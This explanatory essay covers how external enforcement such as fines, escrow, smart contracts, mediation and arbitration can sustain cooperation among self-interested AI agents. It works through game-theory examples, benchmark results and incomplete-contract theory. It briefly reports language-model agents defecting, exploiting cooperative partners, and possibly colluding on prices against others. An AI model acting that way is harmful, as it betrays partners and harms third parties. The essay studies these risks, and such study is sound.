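# Limits of External Enforcement for Cooperation Between AI Agents

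## What external enforcement is and what it needs

External enforcement is any arrangement outside a group of agents that changes the consequences of breaking an agreement or makes breaking it impossible. People and firms use courts, deposits and credit records for this purpose. AI agents now need external enforcement too. These are systems that plan and carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, such as booking travel, ordering parts or negotiating a delivery date. Most of today's agents consist of a large language model and the software that lets it act. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If two agents share a principal, that principal can rewrite or switch off either one when it spoils the other's work. Agents with different principals have no common superior, so something else has to hold them to their agreements.

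Businesses have started to build external enforcement for AI agents. Mastercard launched a service in June 2026 that lets AI agents complete transactions with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). The American Arbitration Association, a private provider of dispute resolution, and the technology company Integra Ledger have released the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for deals that agents make. The Paypers reports that they did so because a deal between two agents today typically has no verifiable terms, no settled jurisdiction and no clear route to a remedy. Both organisations have an interest in finding such a gap, but the academic literature describes a similar one. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that people and firms can use courts because states register them, and that AI agents have no comparable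 identity and registration system.

### Why a promise is not enough

Agents need enforceable agreements most in a social dilemma, where each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Suppose two firms' agents, A and B, work on a joint project, and each can do its share properly (cooperate) or skimp on it (defect). Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

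| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, agent A gets more by defecting whatever agent B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating; if B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The prisoner's dilemma is one of four social dilemmas in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on which recent language models consistently defected when they played a single round with no mechanism to support cooperation.

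A promise alone doesn't change the payoffs in the table. Real deals can be worse than the table suggests, because the two sides seldom act at the same time. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that the costs of cooperating often come early and the benefits late, which gives a side that has already received its benefits a reason to stop cooperating.

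Now suppose A and B agree that a defector pays a fine F to the other agent. A lone defector then keeps 5 − F and its victim receives F. If both defect, the two fines cancel and each still earns 1.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | F, 5 − F |
| **A defects** | 5 − F, F | 1, 1 |

If its partner cooperates, an agent does better by cooperating when 3 is more than 5 − F, that is, when the fine F exceeds 2. If its partner defects, it does better by cooperating when F exceeds 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice in both cases, and self-interested agents will cooperate. With a fine of 1.5, each agent would still defect against a cooperator (3.5 beats 3) but would cooperate against a defector, because the fine exceeds 1. The two agents then compete over which of them gets to defect while the other cooperates.

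A fine of 2.5 deters breaking the deal but does not fully compensate the victim, who would end with 2.5. Only a fine of 3 would leave the victim as well off as if its partner had kept the deal. If the fine deters both parties, nobody pays it, but this requires both to believe it would be enforced.

### Four steps, and what each one presupposes

External enforcement requires someone to set the terms, observe the conduct, establish that a breach took place, and then apply the sanction, or else to block the act before it happens. If any of these steps fails, the fine F is in effect zero and the lone defector keeps the payoff of 5.

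To fix the terms, the parties must be able to foresee what will matter and describe it in a way that they and the enforcer all understand alike. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats a contract as a test on the whole course of its performance, with the value 1 if events satisfied the terms and 0 if they did not. A way of acting complies if it passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for bad luck such as spoiled stock or a lost delivery. In the example of A and B, the test is trivial. Real agreements often leave several courses of conduct open or demand something that events have made impossible. Economists call agreements with such gaps incomplete contracts.

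Even a completely worded agreement can fail if the two sides understand it differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, warns that a data field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can have different operational meanings in different organisations. Fines don't prevent this kind of failure, because neither agent intends to cheat.

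External enforcement also needs to establish who agreed to the terms. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that a shopper who gives an agent $3,000 for a holiday has approved a budget but not every choice within it. The protocol records the terms on offer and what the agent accepted, and holds high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. Such a log can settle which terms the agent accepted, but it can't fill gaps in those terms.

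An enforcer can observe a party's conduct only if there is a record that extends beyond that party. Reid and colleagues note that, by default, each organisation's logs and monitoring stay within that organisation and do not combine into a joint account. Physical facts are even harder to establish. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a contract about a building's appearance, which a program cannot act on without a reliable digital source for what the building looks like.

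A party may know that a breach occurred, but someone still has to prove it to an outsider. Conduct is observable if the other party can see it, and verifiable if that party can prove it to whoever enforces the agreement. Suppose A buys a market analysis from B. On reading it, A can tell that B did sloppy work, so the quality is observable. But the payment system has only a receipt showing that the file arrived on time. Unless A can demonstrate the sloppiness by a standard the enforcer applies, the quality is not verifiable and no fine can depend on it.

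Even with proof, the parties need a way to settle disputes. Reid and colleagues recommend that agreements name an authoritative one, because otherwise each principal can insist that its own agent behaved correctly and the dispute goes unresolved. The evidence must also link the act to a particular agent, and that agent to a principal.

A sanction requires a target that has something to lose and is within the enforcer's reach. AI agents fit this poorly. They are not legal persons, and Reid and colleagues remark that, unlike employees, they face no real consequences for breaking an organisation's standards. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to address this. One is for the law to require every contracting agent to have a registered person or company that is responsible for what it does. But legal systems seldom hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and an agent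 told to "go make $1 million" may do many things its principal did not foresee. The other is for the law to treat agents somewhat like corporations, able to sue and be sued in their own name. They would then need their own assets for a court to seize.

### Punishing a breach and preventing it

A fine penalizes defection but leaves it possible. Blocking removes the option, as when a payment system does not release funds until delivery. A fine has to increase with the reward for defecting. If the reward for lone defection in the example rises from 5 to 9, a fine of 2.5 no longer deters anyone, and the fine must exceed 6. A mechanism that makes defection impossible works equally well at either reward.

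Blocking a breach, however, requires more precise terms than fining someone for it afterwards. A block takes effect before anyone has looked into the circumstances, so its designers must decide in advance exactly what counts as a breach, while a judge who imposes a fine can still hear why the delivery was late. A block can also be less firm than it looks. Chan and colleagues describe a commitment that works by altering an agent's weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour) so that it will take the promised action. The user can escape the commitment by shutting the agent down.

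Reversal lies somewhere between the two. The system lets a transaction go through and undoes it if something turns out to be wrong, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. But nobody can undo a physical injury, and Chan and colleagues add that easy reversal weakens the incentive to supervise agents properly. For high-value commitments, Reid and colleagues suggest human approval beforehand and a cancellation period afterwards, although they concede that contesting a deal proceeds only at human speed.

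### The kinds of infrastructure

Cooperation infrastructure consists of the shared systems that supply enforcement or information between agents. Most of these systems serve only one or two of the four steps, so a working arrangement usually needs several.

Identity systems link an agent, or a particular action, to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to the person it is registered to. The name doesn't have to be public, because a trusted intermediary can hold it and disclose it only if a legal claim arises.

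In escrow, a third party holds money or goods until the parties have met agreed conditions. In the running example, A and B could each deposit 2.5 before starting work, and the escrow service would hand a lone defector's deposit to the other agent. This ensures that a defector can pay, but it ties up capital while the work goes on.

A self-executing contract, or smart contract, is a program that carries out a transfer when a coded condition holds. A vending machine is an earlier mechanical version. On a blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls, agent A can commit to a conditional payment and agent B can inspect the commitment before relying on it. B does not have to sue to get paid, but the program must be able to check whether the condition holds.

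Reputation records show an agent's past conduct to later partners, so the penalty for bad conduct is lost business. According to Tewolde and colleagues, this can sustain cooperation among self-interested players only if they see enough of one another's history and are likely to play again. Agents also need lasting identities, since one with a bad history could otherwise return under a new name.

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that chooses an agent's action for it. For example, a mediator could publish a rule that it will cooperate for both A and B if both delegate to it, but defect on behalf of the delegating agent if only one does. Under this rule, an agent never earns less by delegating than by defecting on its own. If the other agent delegates, delegating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. Otherwise, the two options earn the same. This requires no fine, but it works only because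 the agents have handed over control of their moves.

Arbitration is a private ruling that the parties have agreed in advance to accept. The American Arbitration Association and its international division already offer an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Both parties must opt in, and a human arbitrator reviews the system's draft decision (AAA-ICDR, 2026). Other schemes are still plans. *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports one from Circle, a digital-currency company, in which AI and human arbitrators would review disputed work by agents and decide whether to release the payment.

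Unlike all of these, courts can compel parties who never agreed to any private scheme, and can seize property to satisfy a judgment. But they need jurisdiction and a legal person to act against, which for now means the agent's principal.

### What the agents themselves bring

Chan and colleagues compare infrastructure of this kind to traffic lights and roundabouts, and changes to the agents themselves to driver training. They treat the two as complements. A traffic light is of little use to someone who cannot steer. For AI agents, the counterpart of driving skill is cooperative competence, the abilities and dispositions within an agent that let it find, make, read, revise and keep mutually beneficial agreements.

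The definition includes both abilities and dispositions because an agent may have one without the other. Sajja and colleagues define three model contractors to show the difference. A "rational complier" does as well for itself as it can within the terms. A "rational exploiter" is just as capable, but breaks the terms whenever it would gain by doing so against a partner who keeps them. A "rational conditional complier" keeps the contract until it observes a violation by the other side, and from then on defends itself. None of the three has to care about its partner. They differ in how they treat an agreement after making it. Sajja and colleagues acknowledge that without repeated dealings, reputation or a third-party enforcer, keeping the agreement may not be in an agent's interest.

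Hadfield and Koh describe another ability, which they call normative competence. People who work together use shared norms about what is reasonable to fill the gaps in their agreements, and Hadfield and Koh ask how to build agents that can do the same.

Enforcement needs these abilities even in the simple case of A and B. The fine of 2.5 exists only once both agents have agreed to it. One of them has to notice that both would gain by giving up the chance to cheat, propose a fine above 2, and describe skimping in terms that an escrow service could check. The other has to understand the offer well enough to see that 3 is better than 1.

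## What enforcement achieves when terms can be written and checked

The fine of 2.5 works for A and B partly because their situation is simple. Each has only two possible actions, both know the payoffs, and the escrow service can tell who skimped. In conditions like these, external enforcement can get full cooperation from agents that care only about themselves.

Tewolde's main argument for cooperation infrastructure, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, is that it can make cooperation profitable even for an agent that places no value on its partner's welfare. This matters on open platforms, where agents come from different developers and serve users with different goals. One developer can train its model to be considerate but can't make the others do the same, and if considerate agents earn less, users may replace them. Making agents more capable may not help either, since two studies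 from 2025 found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. Tewolde therefore proposes changing the interaction rather than the agents' goals, and describes such mechanisms as "morality-agnostic". Some researchers think agents will also need to care about each other, but this argument doesn't depend on that.

### The formal-contracting theorem

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proves a strong version of the claim for Markov games, a broad class of situations that unfold over many steps. At each step the game is in some state, such as the positions of the cars on a road, and every agent picks an action. The state and the actions together determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. The game is fully observed if all agents always know the state.

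Christoffersen and colleagues add a stage before play begins. One agent proposes a contract, which is a rule for transferring reward between agents depending on what happens in the game. If all the others accept it, the transfers take place automatically during play. Otherwise, the agents play the original game.

The theorem is that if the agents have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game is socially optimal, meaning the agents' total reward is as high as the game allows. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its plan while the others keep theirs. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must meet this condition from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats. Agent B might threaten to reject any contract that leaves it with less than 4. But if A offers a contract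 worth 2 to B, and B would get 1 without it, B does better by accepting, so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium it accepts.

The running example shows why the theorem holds. Without a contract, A and B earn 1 each, although they could earn a total of 6. Suppose A makes the proposal. If it proposes only the fine of 2.5, each agent earns 3. But A can do better by adding a clause that makes B pay A 2 whatever happens. The payoffs are then as follows, with A's first.

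| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 1 | 4.5, 0.5 |
| **A defects** | 4.5, 0.5 | 3, −1 |

Each agent still does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. A gets 5 and B gets 1. B would also get 1 by rejecting the contract, so it has no reason to refuse.

No equilibrium can have a total below 6. B can always reject the contract and defect, so B gets at least 1 in any equilibrium. If the total were below 6, A would therefore get less than 5. A could then gain by proposing a contract that secures cooperation and pays B slightly more than 1, because B would accept and A would keep almost 5. A wants the total to be as large as possible because A keeps everything above B's 1.

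This also means that a socially optimal outcome can be unfair. The deal raises the total from 2 to 6, but the proposer takes the entire gain.

The proof makes three assumptions about the enforcer and the contracts. First, the available contracts must include one that makes cooperation worthwhile. If A and B could only choose a fine of 1.5, one of them would still defect in any stable outcome without randomisation, and the total would be 5. Second, deviations must be detectable so that transfers can depend on them. Third, the transfers must be binding. In this model, an agent can reject a contract but cannot break one once accepted.

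The result also assumes that agents can pay and that a unit of reward is worth the same to whoever receives it. Tewolde and colleagues give the counterexample of an item with sentimental value, which is worth more to its owner than to anyone else. Christoffersen and colleagues construct another case in which the result fails, because several agents can make proposals.

Binding transfers are harder to do without than they might seem. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) study agents that each promise to pay another if the other follows a prescribed strategy. The money could sit in escrow until someone has checked compliance. In the running example, if B switched from cooperation to defection, B would gain 2 and A would lose 3. A would therefore be willing to pay B enough to keep it cooperating, and B would do the same for A.

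In some games, though, these promises don't make the best outcome a Nash equilibrium of the whole interaction, because an agent can pay the others to do their part while abandoning its own. Liu and colleagues fix this with a mediator that combines the payments and the prescribed actions into one binding offer, which each agent must accept or decline as a whole. With this mediator, an equilibrium can support any socially optimal outcome of any finite game.

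### Agents that learn to use contracts

The theorem describes what agents do in equilibrium, but not how they get there. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards, will get little out of a contract until it has learned how to act under one. Before then, it may learn to reject contracts, and so never get the experience that would show their value.

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, addresses this with a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). The agents first practise the game under many different contracts, until they can act sensibly under any of them. They learn which contracts to propose and accept only after this, when they have a realistic idea of what each is worth.

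The researchers tested contracting with groups of two, four and eight agents in five settings. Some settings were single-move games, and the others simulated traffic, pollution management and the use of a shared resource. In a pollution problem, for instance, a contract can reward an agent for cleaning up waste that harms everyone. Selfish agents achieved higher total rewards with contracts than without.

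Haupt and colleagues also consider partial observability, where agents don't observe everything. They prove that a richer set of contracts still leads to higher welfare, but they don't extend the guarantee of a social optimum to this case. Allowing more kinds of contract therefore improves what the agents could achieve, but also gives them more contracts to explore.

### Four mechanisms compared

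Agents built on language models usually act after reading a description of the situation, without thousands of practice rounds. CoopEval (Tewolde et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tests how well such agents use different mechanisms, keeping the models and games fixed.

The six models, from 2024 and 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The experimenters told each model to maximise its own points, and hid the names of the games and actions to keep the models from recalling textbook answers. Every combination of models played three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

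One of the five games is the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players can each contribute to a pool that grows by half before all three share it equally, so a player gets back only half of each unit they contribute. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each have a reason to undercut the other until both charge the lowest price. Cooperation in this game amounts to price-fixing, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude against others. The stag hunt serves as a baseline because cooperating is already the best response to a partner who cooperates.

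Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem for all four mechanisms (repetition, reputation, mediation and contracting). If a single-round game has an outcome that every player strictly prefers to one of the game's Nash equilibria, then under any of these mechanisms the players can achieve that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough.

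The proofs follow a common pattern in which the players cooperate until someone deviates, then fall back on the bad equilibrium. Suppose A and B have an 80% chance of another round after each one, as in CoopEval. They can expect five rounds in total, so each earns 15 on average by cooperating throughout. An agent that defects at the start gets 5 and then, on average, four rounds at 1, for a total of 9. In the proof for contracting, every player who cooperates collects a large enough payment from each of the others. For A and B, this gives the same payoffs as the fine.

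This guarantee is weaker than the one for formal contracting, where every subgame-perfect equilibrium is optimal. It ensures that a cooperative subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, but universal defection remains an equilibrium. A CoopEval contract takes effect only if all players sign, so a player who expects the others to refuse gains nothing by signing. For the reputation variant that shows only a partner's own record, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that a cooperative Nash equilibrium exists, and it may depend on threats that no player would want to carry out.

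For mediation and contracting, the models had to design the mechanism themselves. Each model proposed a mediator or contract, all the models voted on the proposals, and they then played the game under the winning one. The table shows average scores across the four social dilemmas, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the results of a separate selection test.

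| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not tested |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.227 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The margins of error for contracting and mediation overlap, so it is uncertain which did better. Both did far better than no mechanism, but the reputation systems did poorly, even though in theory they should do about as well as the rest. Tewolde attributes this to the models finding some mechanisms easier to understand. An agent can read the changed incentives directly in a contract, but with a reputation record it has to work out what a history implies about its next partner. Adding information made reputation work less well, as the variant that traced the records of earlier partners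 had the lower score. The models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

Tewolde cautions that the benchmark tests only particular implementations. For example, the reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on what counted as good conduct, and a version with an explicit norm might do better.

Contracting worked partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, regardless of what the other players did. In the trust game, most models proposed such contracts only 50–67% of the time. Mediation scored lower mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator even after the group had chosen one.

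The average score under contracting was high, but scores differed greatly between models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, above the payoff from full cooperation, which is possible because contracts can transfer payoffs between players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.557, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". In the public goods game, it earned less on average than it would have if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs. As in the formal-contracting theorem, a large total payoff doesn't guarantee that every party does well.

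### What happens when successful agents spread

If people copy agents that earn more and drop those that earn less, the mix of agents will change. CoopEval simulates this with replicator dynamics, a standard way to represent evolution in game theory. All six models start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation multiplies a model's share by e^(0.1u), where u is its payoff against the current population, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

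Without a mechanism, selection removed the little cooperation there was. Only GPT-4o still cooperated regularly, about half the time in three of the four dilemmas. The other models exploited it, its share fell towards zero, and the average score dropped from 0.072 to 0.021.

Under repetition, mediation and contracting, selection instead raises scores to between 0.99 and 1. In the running example, a defector who faces no fine always earns more than a cooperator would against the same partner. The fine of 2.5 reverses this, so cooperators spread.

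Selection can also remove agents that rely on other agents' mistakes. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen went from the second-best score in the original population to the second-worst by the end of the simulation, because the models it had done well against were disappearing.

This supports Tewolde's argument that enforcement can withstand competitive pressure, whereas concern for others might not. But the simulation only selected among six existing models, none of which had been trained to exploit the mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues leave open how well the mechanisms would hold up against agents built to do so.

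*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a barter market in which 18 self-interested agents, all based on DeepSeek-V3, traded for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. An agent could also take a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return.

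Mediation worked best of the eight conditions Ng and Shen compared. Agents could hand a trade to a neutral program that either carried out both sides or cancelled it. Ng and Shen then attacked this market with hostile agents, revising the attackers' instructions six times to make the attacks more damaging. The worst attack reduced the honest agents' utility by 13.3%, but trade continued.

According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which reviews this and similar experiments, mediation also did better than costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. Ng and Shen concluded that preventing defection works better than punishing it. In a mediated trade, neither side can walk away after the other has delivered.

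### Hidden actions, surprises and exit

In all these experiments, the enforcer has accurate information about what the agents did. The software that runs CoopEval records every action and applies the contract's payments without error or dispute. In Ng and Shen's market, goods have a type and a quantity but no quality, so an agent can fail to deliver but can't pass off poor goods as good ones.

A CoopEval contract can also cover everything that might happen, because it specifies one payment for each action and no game has more than four actions. Agents find contracting harder when events are less predictable. When Sajja and Zimmermann had agents negotiate contracts in ordinary language, the agents did well if chance played little part. In one highly random environment, however, only three of nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator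 outperformed the models. Wyse and colleagues found that agents also did poorly on CT-Bench, a test of bargaining and contracting, when the two sides' situations were asymmetric.

CoopEval players also can't leave. A player can refuse to sign a contract, but it must then play the same game with the same partners. It can't move to another platform, abandon its identity to escape a payment, or make a deal that the enforcer doesn't see.

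## Agreements that cannot cover every case

Ordinary agreements are harder to write than the contracts in CoopEval. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably don't mean to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. An escrow service that applied the contract as written would get both cases wrong.

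### Where the gaps come from

The parties to an agreement will not think of some events, and others are hard to describe before they happen. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) imagines a power plant that needs pure coal from the mine next door. Coal can contain many impurities, and when the two firms sign a contract, neither knows which one will matter ten years later.

Parties also leave out events they do foresee. Every clause takes effort to think through and draft, and the parties may later dispute it or a court may get it wrong. Other clauses would be useless because no enforcer could establish whether the event had happened.

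Parties leave some gaps deliberately. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties may prefer to wait until they know more, and then renegotiate or let an adjudicator decide. A party may also avoid raising an issue to protect private information. If a supplier's agent asks for a clause about delays at a particular factory, the buyer learns that the supplier expects trouble there.

An example shows the loss that a gap in a contract can cause. Suppose agent B transports chilled food for agent A. Road is the better route on half of all days and rail on the other half. Both agents can see each morning which route is better, but the escrow service that enforces their contract can't. B always saves 2 by going by road. The table shows what each agent earns, with A's payoff first.

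| | Road day | Rail day |
|---|---|---|
| **B goes by road** | 7, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **B goes by rail** | 3, 1 | 9, 1 |

The right route yields a total of 10 and the wrong one 4. Whichever route the contract fixes in advance, the agents get 10 on half the days and 4 on the other half, an average of 7. If the contract leaves the choice to B, the average is still 7, because B earns 3 by road and 1 by rail on any day and so always goes by road.

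### Who decides when the contract is silent

In the 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, and later Hart and John Moore, asked who decides what a contract leaves out. They called the right to make these decisions the residual control right and identified it with ownership, so the owner of an asset decides how to use it wherever the contract doesn't specify it.

In the coal example, the mine's owner may have the right to supply high-ash coal. It can then demand a high price for cleaner coal, because the power plant has no good alternative nearby. Economists call this hold-up. If the power plant buys the mine, it can order the mine to supply cleaner coal.

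The same idea solves the transport problem. Suppose the contract lets A name the route each morning and requires B to follow it. A earns 7 rather than 3 by naming road on a road day, and 9 rather than 1 by naming rail on a rail day. A therefore always names the right route, and the average total rises to 10. The escrow service still can't tell the two kinds of day apart, but it only has to check that B took the route A named.

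B could also buy the food from A for a fixed sum and keep all the proceeds, which economists call selling the project to the agent. B would then bear the full cost of a wrong route and would choose the right one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that this works if the agent is indifferent to risk and can afford the price. An AI agent with no assets of its own would need its principal's money to pay the price.

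But moving control has costs. Hart points out that a mine manager who becomes the power plant's employee has less reason to find better ways to run the mine, because the new owner can take part of the gain. Similarly, if A always names the route, B has less reason to look for a cheaper one. And if only B could see which kind of day it was, A's right to choose would be worth little.

A contract can also transfer control when a verifiable event occurs. Hart cites research on venture capital contracts, under which investors may gain control of a start-up's board if its earnings fall below a set level. Similarly, a contract between AI agents could let A decide what to do with a delayed shipment once a temperature sensor's reading passes a limit. The platform can check the reading even if it can't judge what to do with the shipment.

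### How law and custom fill gaps

People manage with incomplete contracts partly because they don't have to settle every gap themselves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a human worker who both earn a reward for each box they carry across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. The worker walks around the vase, even though the worker's contract doesn't mention vases.

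The worker understands that the contract has implied terms as well as express ones. A worker who breaks the vase could be billed for the damage, be fired, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. The worker can also predict which duties a court or community would consider unreasonable, such as finishing the job after the employer has locked the door. Because both sides expect an outsider to fill gaps in a fairly neutral and predictable way, they can risk signing an incomplete contract.

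An AI agent would have to make the same prediction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think developers can give it this ability by building in a list of norms, because they consider such a list as impossible to write as a complete contract. Breaking the vase might be acceptable if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, but not if the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead propose that researchers build AI that can consult the surrounding norms and institutions, as people do.

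Their robot learned from a reward function alone. Today's language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about what is reasonable, and most would probably avoid the vase. It is harder to predict how a particular arbitrator would fill a gap in a contract between two firms, especially if the firms come from industries with different customs. An agent that predicts wrongly may break an implied term without knowing it, and the fine can't deter the agent because it didn't expect one.

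Implied terms also need an enforcer who can interpret them, which a self-executing contract can't do.

### The theorem of Huang and colleagues

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that gaps in contracts limit what enforcement can achieve among self-interested agents. They model the future as a finite set Ω of possible states, where each state ω has a positive probability p(ω). An action profile a lists what every agent does. The welfare W(a, ω) is the sum of the agents' payoffs from profile a in state ω, and W*(ω) is the highest welfare possible in that state. A*(ω) is the set of "first-best" profiles, those that achieve W*(ω).

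The terms available to the parties divide Ω into cells. An enforcer can establish which cell the true state is in, but can't distinguish between states in the same cell. In the transport example, road days and rail days share a cell. A mechanism M is any system of fines, bonuses, restrictions or recommendations that applies the same rule throughout a cell. A cell is incontractible if no single action profile is first-best in all its states. The transport cell is incontractible because road is first-best only on road days and rail only on rail days.

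Let NE(M, ω) be the set of Nash equilibria that self-interested agents can reach under mechanism M in state ω. The cooperation gap is the average amount by which the best of these equilibria falls short of the highest possible welfare:

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − max W(a, ω)], where the maximum is over all a in NE(M, ω).

If the transport contract always requires road, the shortfall is 0 on road days and 6 on rail days, so Δ(M) is 3.

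Huang and colleagues assume that, under every mechanism, the states in which no first-best profile is a Nash equilibrium have a positive total probability (Property 5). The theorem is that, under this assumption, Δ(M) is greater than 0 for every mechanism M.

In the states where no first-best profile is an equilibrium, even the best equilibrium has welfare below W*(ω). In all other states the shortfall is at least 0, because no profile's welfare can exceed W*(ω). The average shortfall is therefore positive.

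Huang and colleagues also state a stronger corollary, that a single positive number η is a lower bound on the gap for every mechanism. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone. There are infinitely many mechanisms, and their gaps could be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which are all positive but have no positive lower bound.

An appendix supplies the missing step. Because there are finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest possible loss, γ, from choosing a profile that isn't first-best. Let p_min be the probability of the least likely state. Every mechanism fails in at least one state and loses at least γ there, so Δ(M) ≥ p_min × γ. In the transport example, γ is 6 and p_min is 1/2, so the bound is 3, which is exactly the loss from fixing the route.

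The bound may be weak when there are many possible states. With a million equally likely states, p_min is one in a million and the guaranteed loss could be negligible. The proof also assumes that every equilibrium is a definite choice of actions, although some games have equilibria only if the agents randomise. Agents that randomised but reached the best outcome 99.9% of the time could lose much less than γ.

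### What the theorem leaves open

Property 5 already contains most of the theorem's conclusion. If no first-best outcome is an equilibrium in some state, it follows almost immediately that the best equilibrium in that state is worse than first-best. The main question is therefore when Property 5 holds.

An incontractible cell does not always cause a loss. The transport cell is incontractible, yet there is no loss if A names the route or B buys the food. A bonus can also close the gap. If A pays B exactly 2 extra for each trip by rail, B earns 3 by either route, so taking the right route every day is an equilibrium. Δ(M) depends only on the best equilibrium, so the gap is 0.

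In practice, such a bonus would be fragile. At 1.9, B would always go by road, and at 2.1 it would always go by rail. Either way, the average total would return to 7. Even at exactly 2, B has no reason of its own to pick the right route. Counting the best equilibrium therefore favors mechanisms, which makes a positive gap more significant but Property 5 harder to satisfy.

The main text and an appendix also define a mechanism differently. The main text requires a mechanism to produce the same game in every state of a cell. Taken literally, this excludes the transport example, where A's payoffs differ between road days and rail days. The appendix requires only that the mechanism's payments be the same across the cell, which is closer to the usual idea of an incomplete contract. The proof works under either definition.

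Huang and colleagues derive Property 5 from more basic conditions in two lemmas. Both concern strict social dilemmas, in which an agent always gains more by defecting than by cooperating. In one lemma, some agent can defect from the first-best outcome without changing the evidence available to the enforcer. The enforcer must then give that agent the same reward or penalty either way, so the agent defects. In the other, the enforcer can detect defection, but the largest reward or penalty it can apply is smaller than the gain from defecting.

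Both lemmas are sound, but the losses in them come from hidden actions and weak sanctions, not from the enforcer confusing one state with another. The prisoner's dilemma between A and B has only one state, so nothing unforeseen can happen in it, yet Property 5 still holds if the escrow service can't detect skimping, or if it can fine a defector only 1.5 when defecting gains 2. Part of the paper's experimental work also creates its gap by hiding the agents' effort from the contract.

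The theorem therefore doesn't show that unforeseen events alone limit enforcement. Huang and colleagues accept that it fails if contracts can cover everything, or if payments can be unlimited and depend on the right outcome. They consider these conditions unrealistic, which is plausible for many deals, but this is an empirical claim that the proof can't establish.

### Getting the parties to reveal what they know

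When A names the route, the contract uses A's knowledge, which works because A's interests favour the right choice. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, show that contracts can often draw on the parties' knowledge even when their interests conflict. Their "irrelevance theorem" gives conditions under which parties lose nothing by being unable to describe future events, as long as they can foresee the possible payoffs and how likely each is. The parties can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

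In the simplest case, A will need one particular good, worth v to it, but neither agent can yet say which one. They agree that B will describe a good when the time comes. A can then accept it and pay v, or reject it and pay nothing. B gets paid only for the right good, so it offers that one. The agents can divide the gains with a payment in advance.

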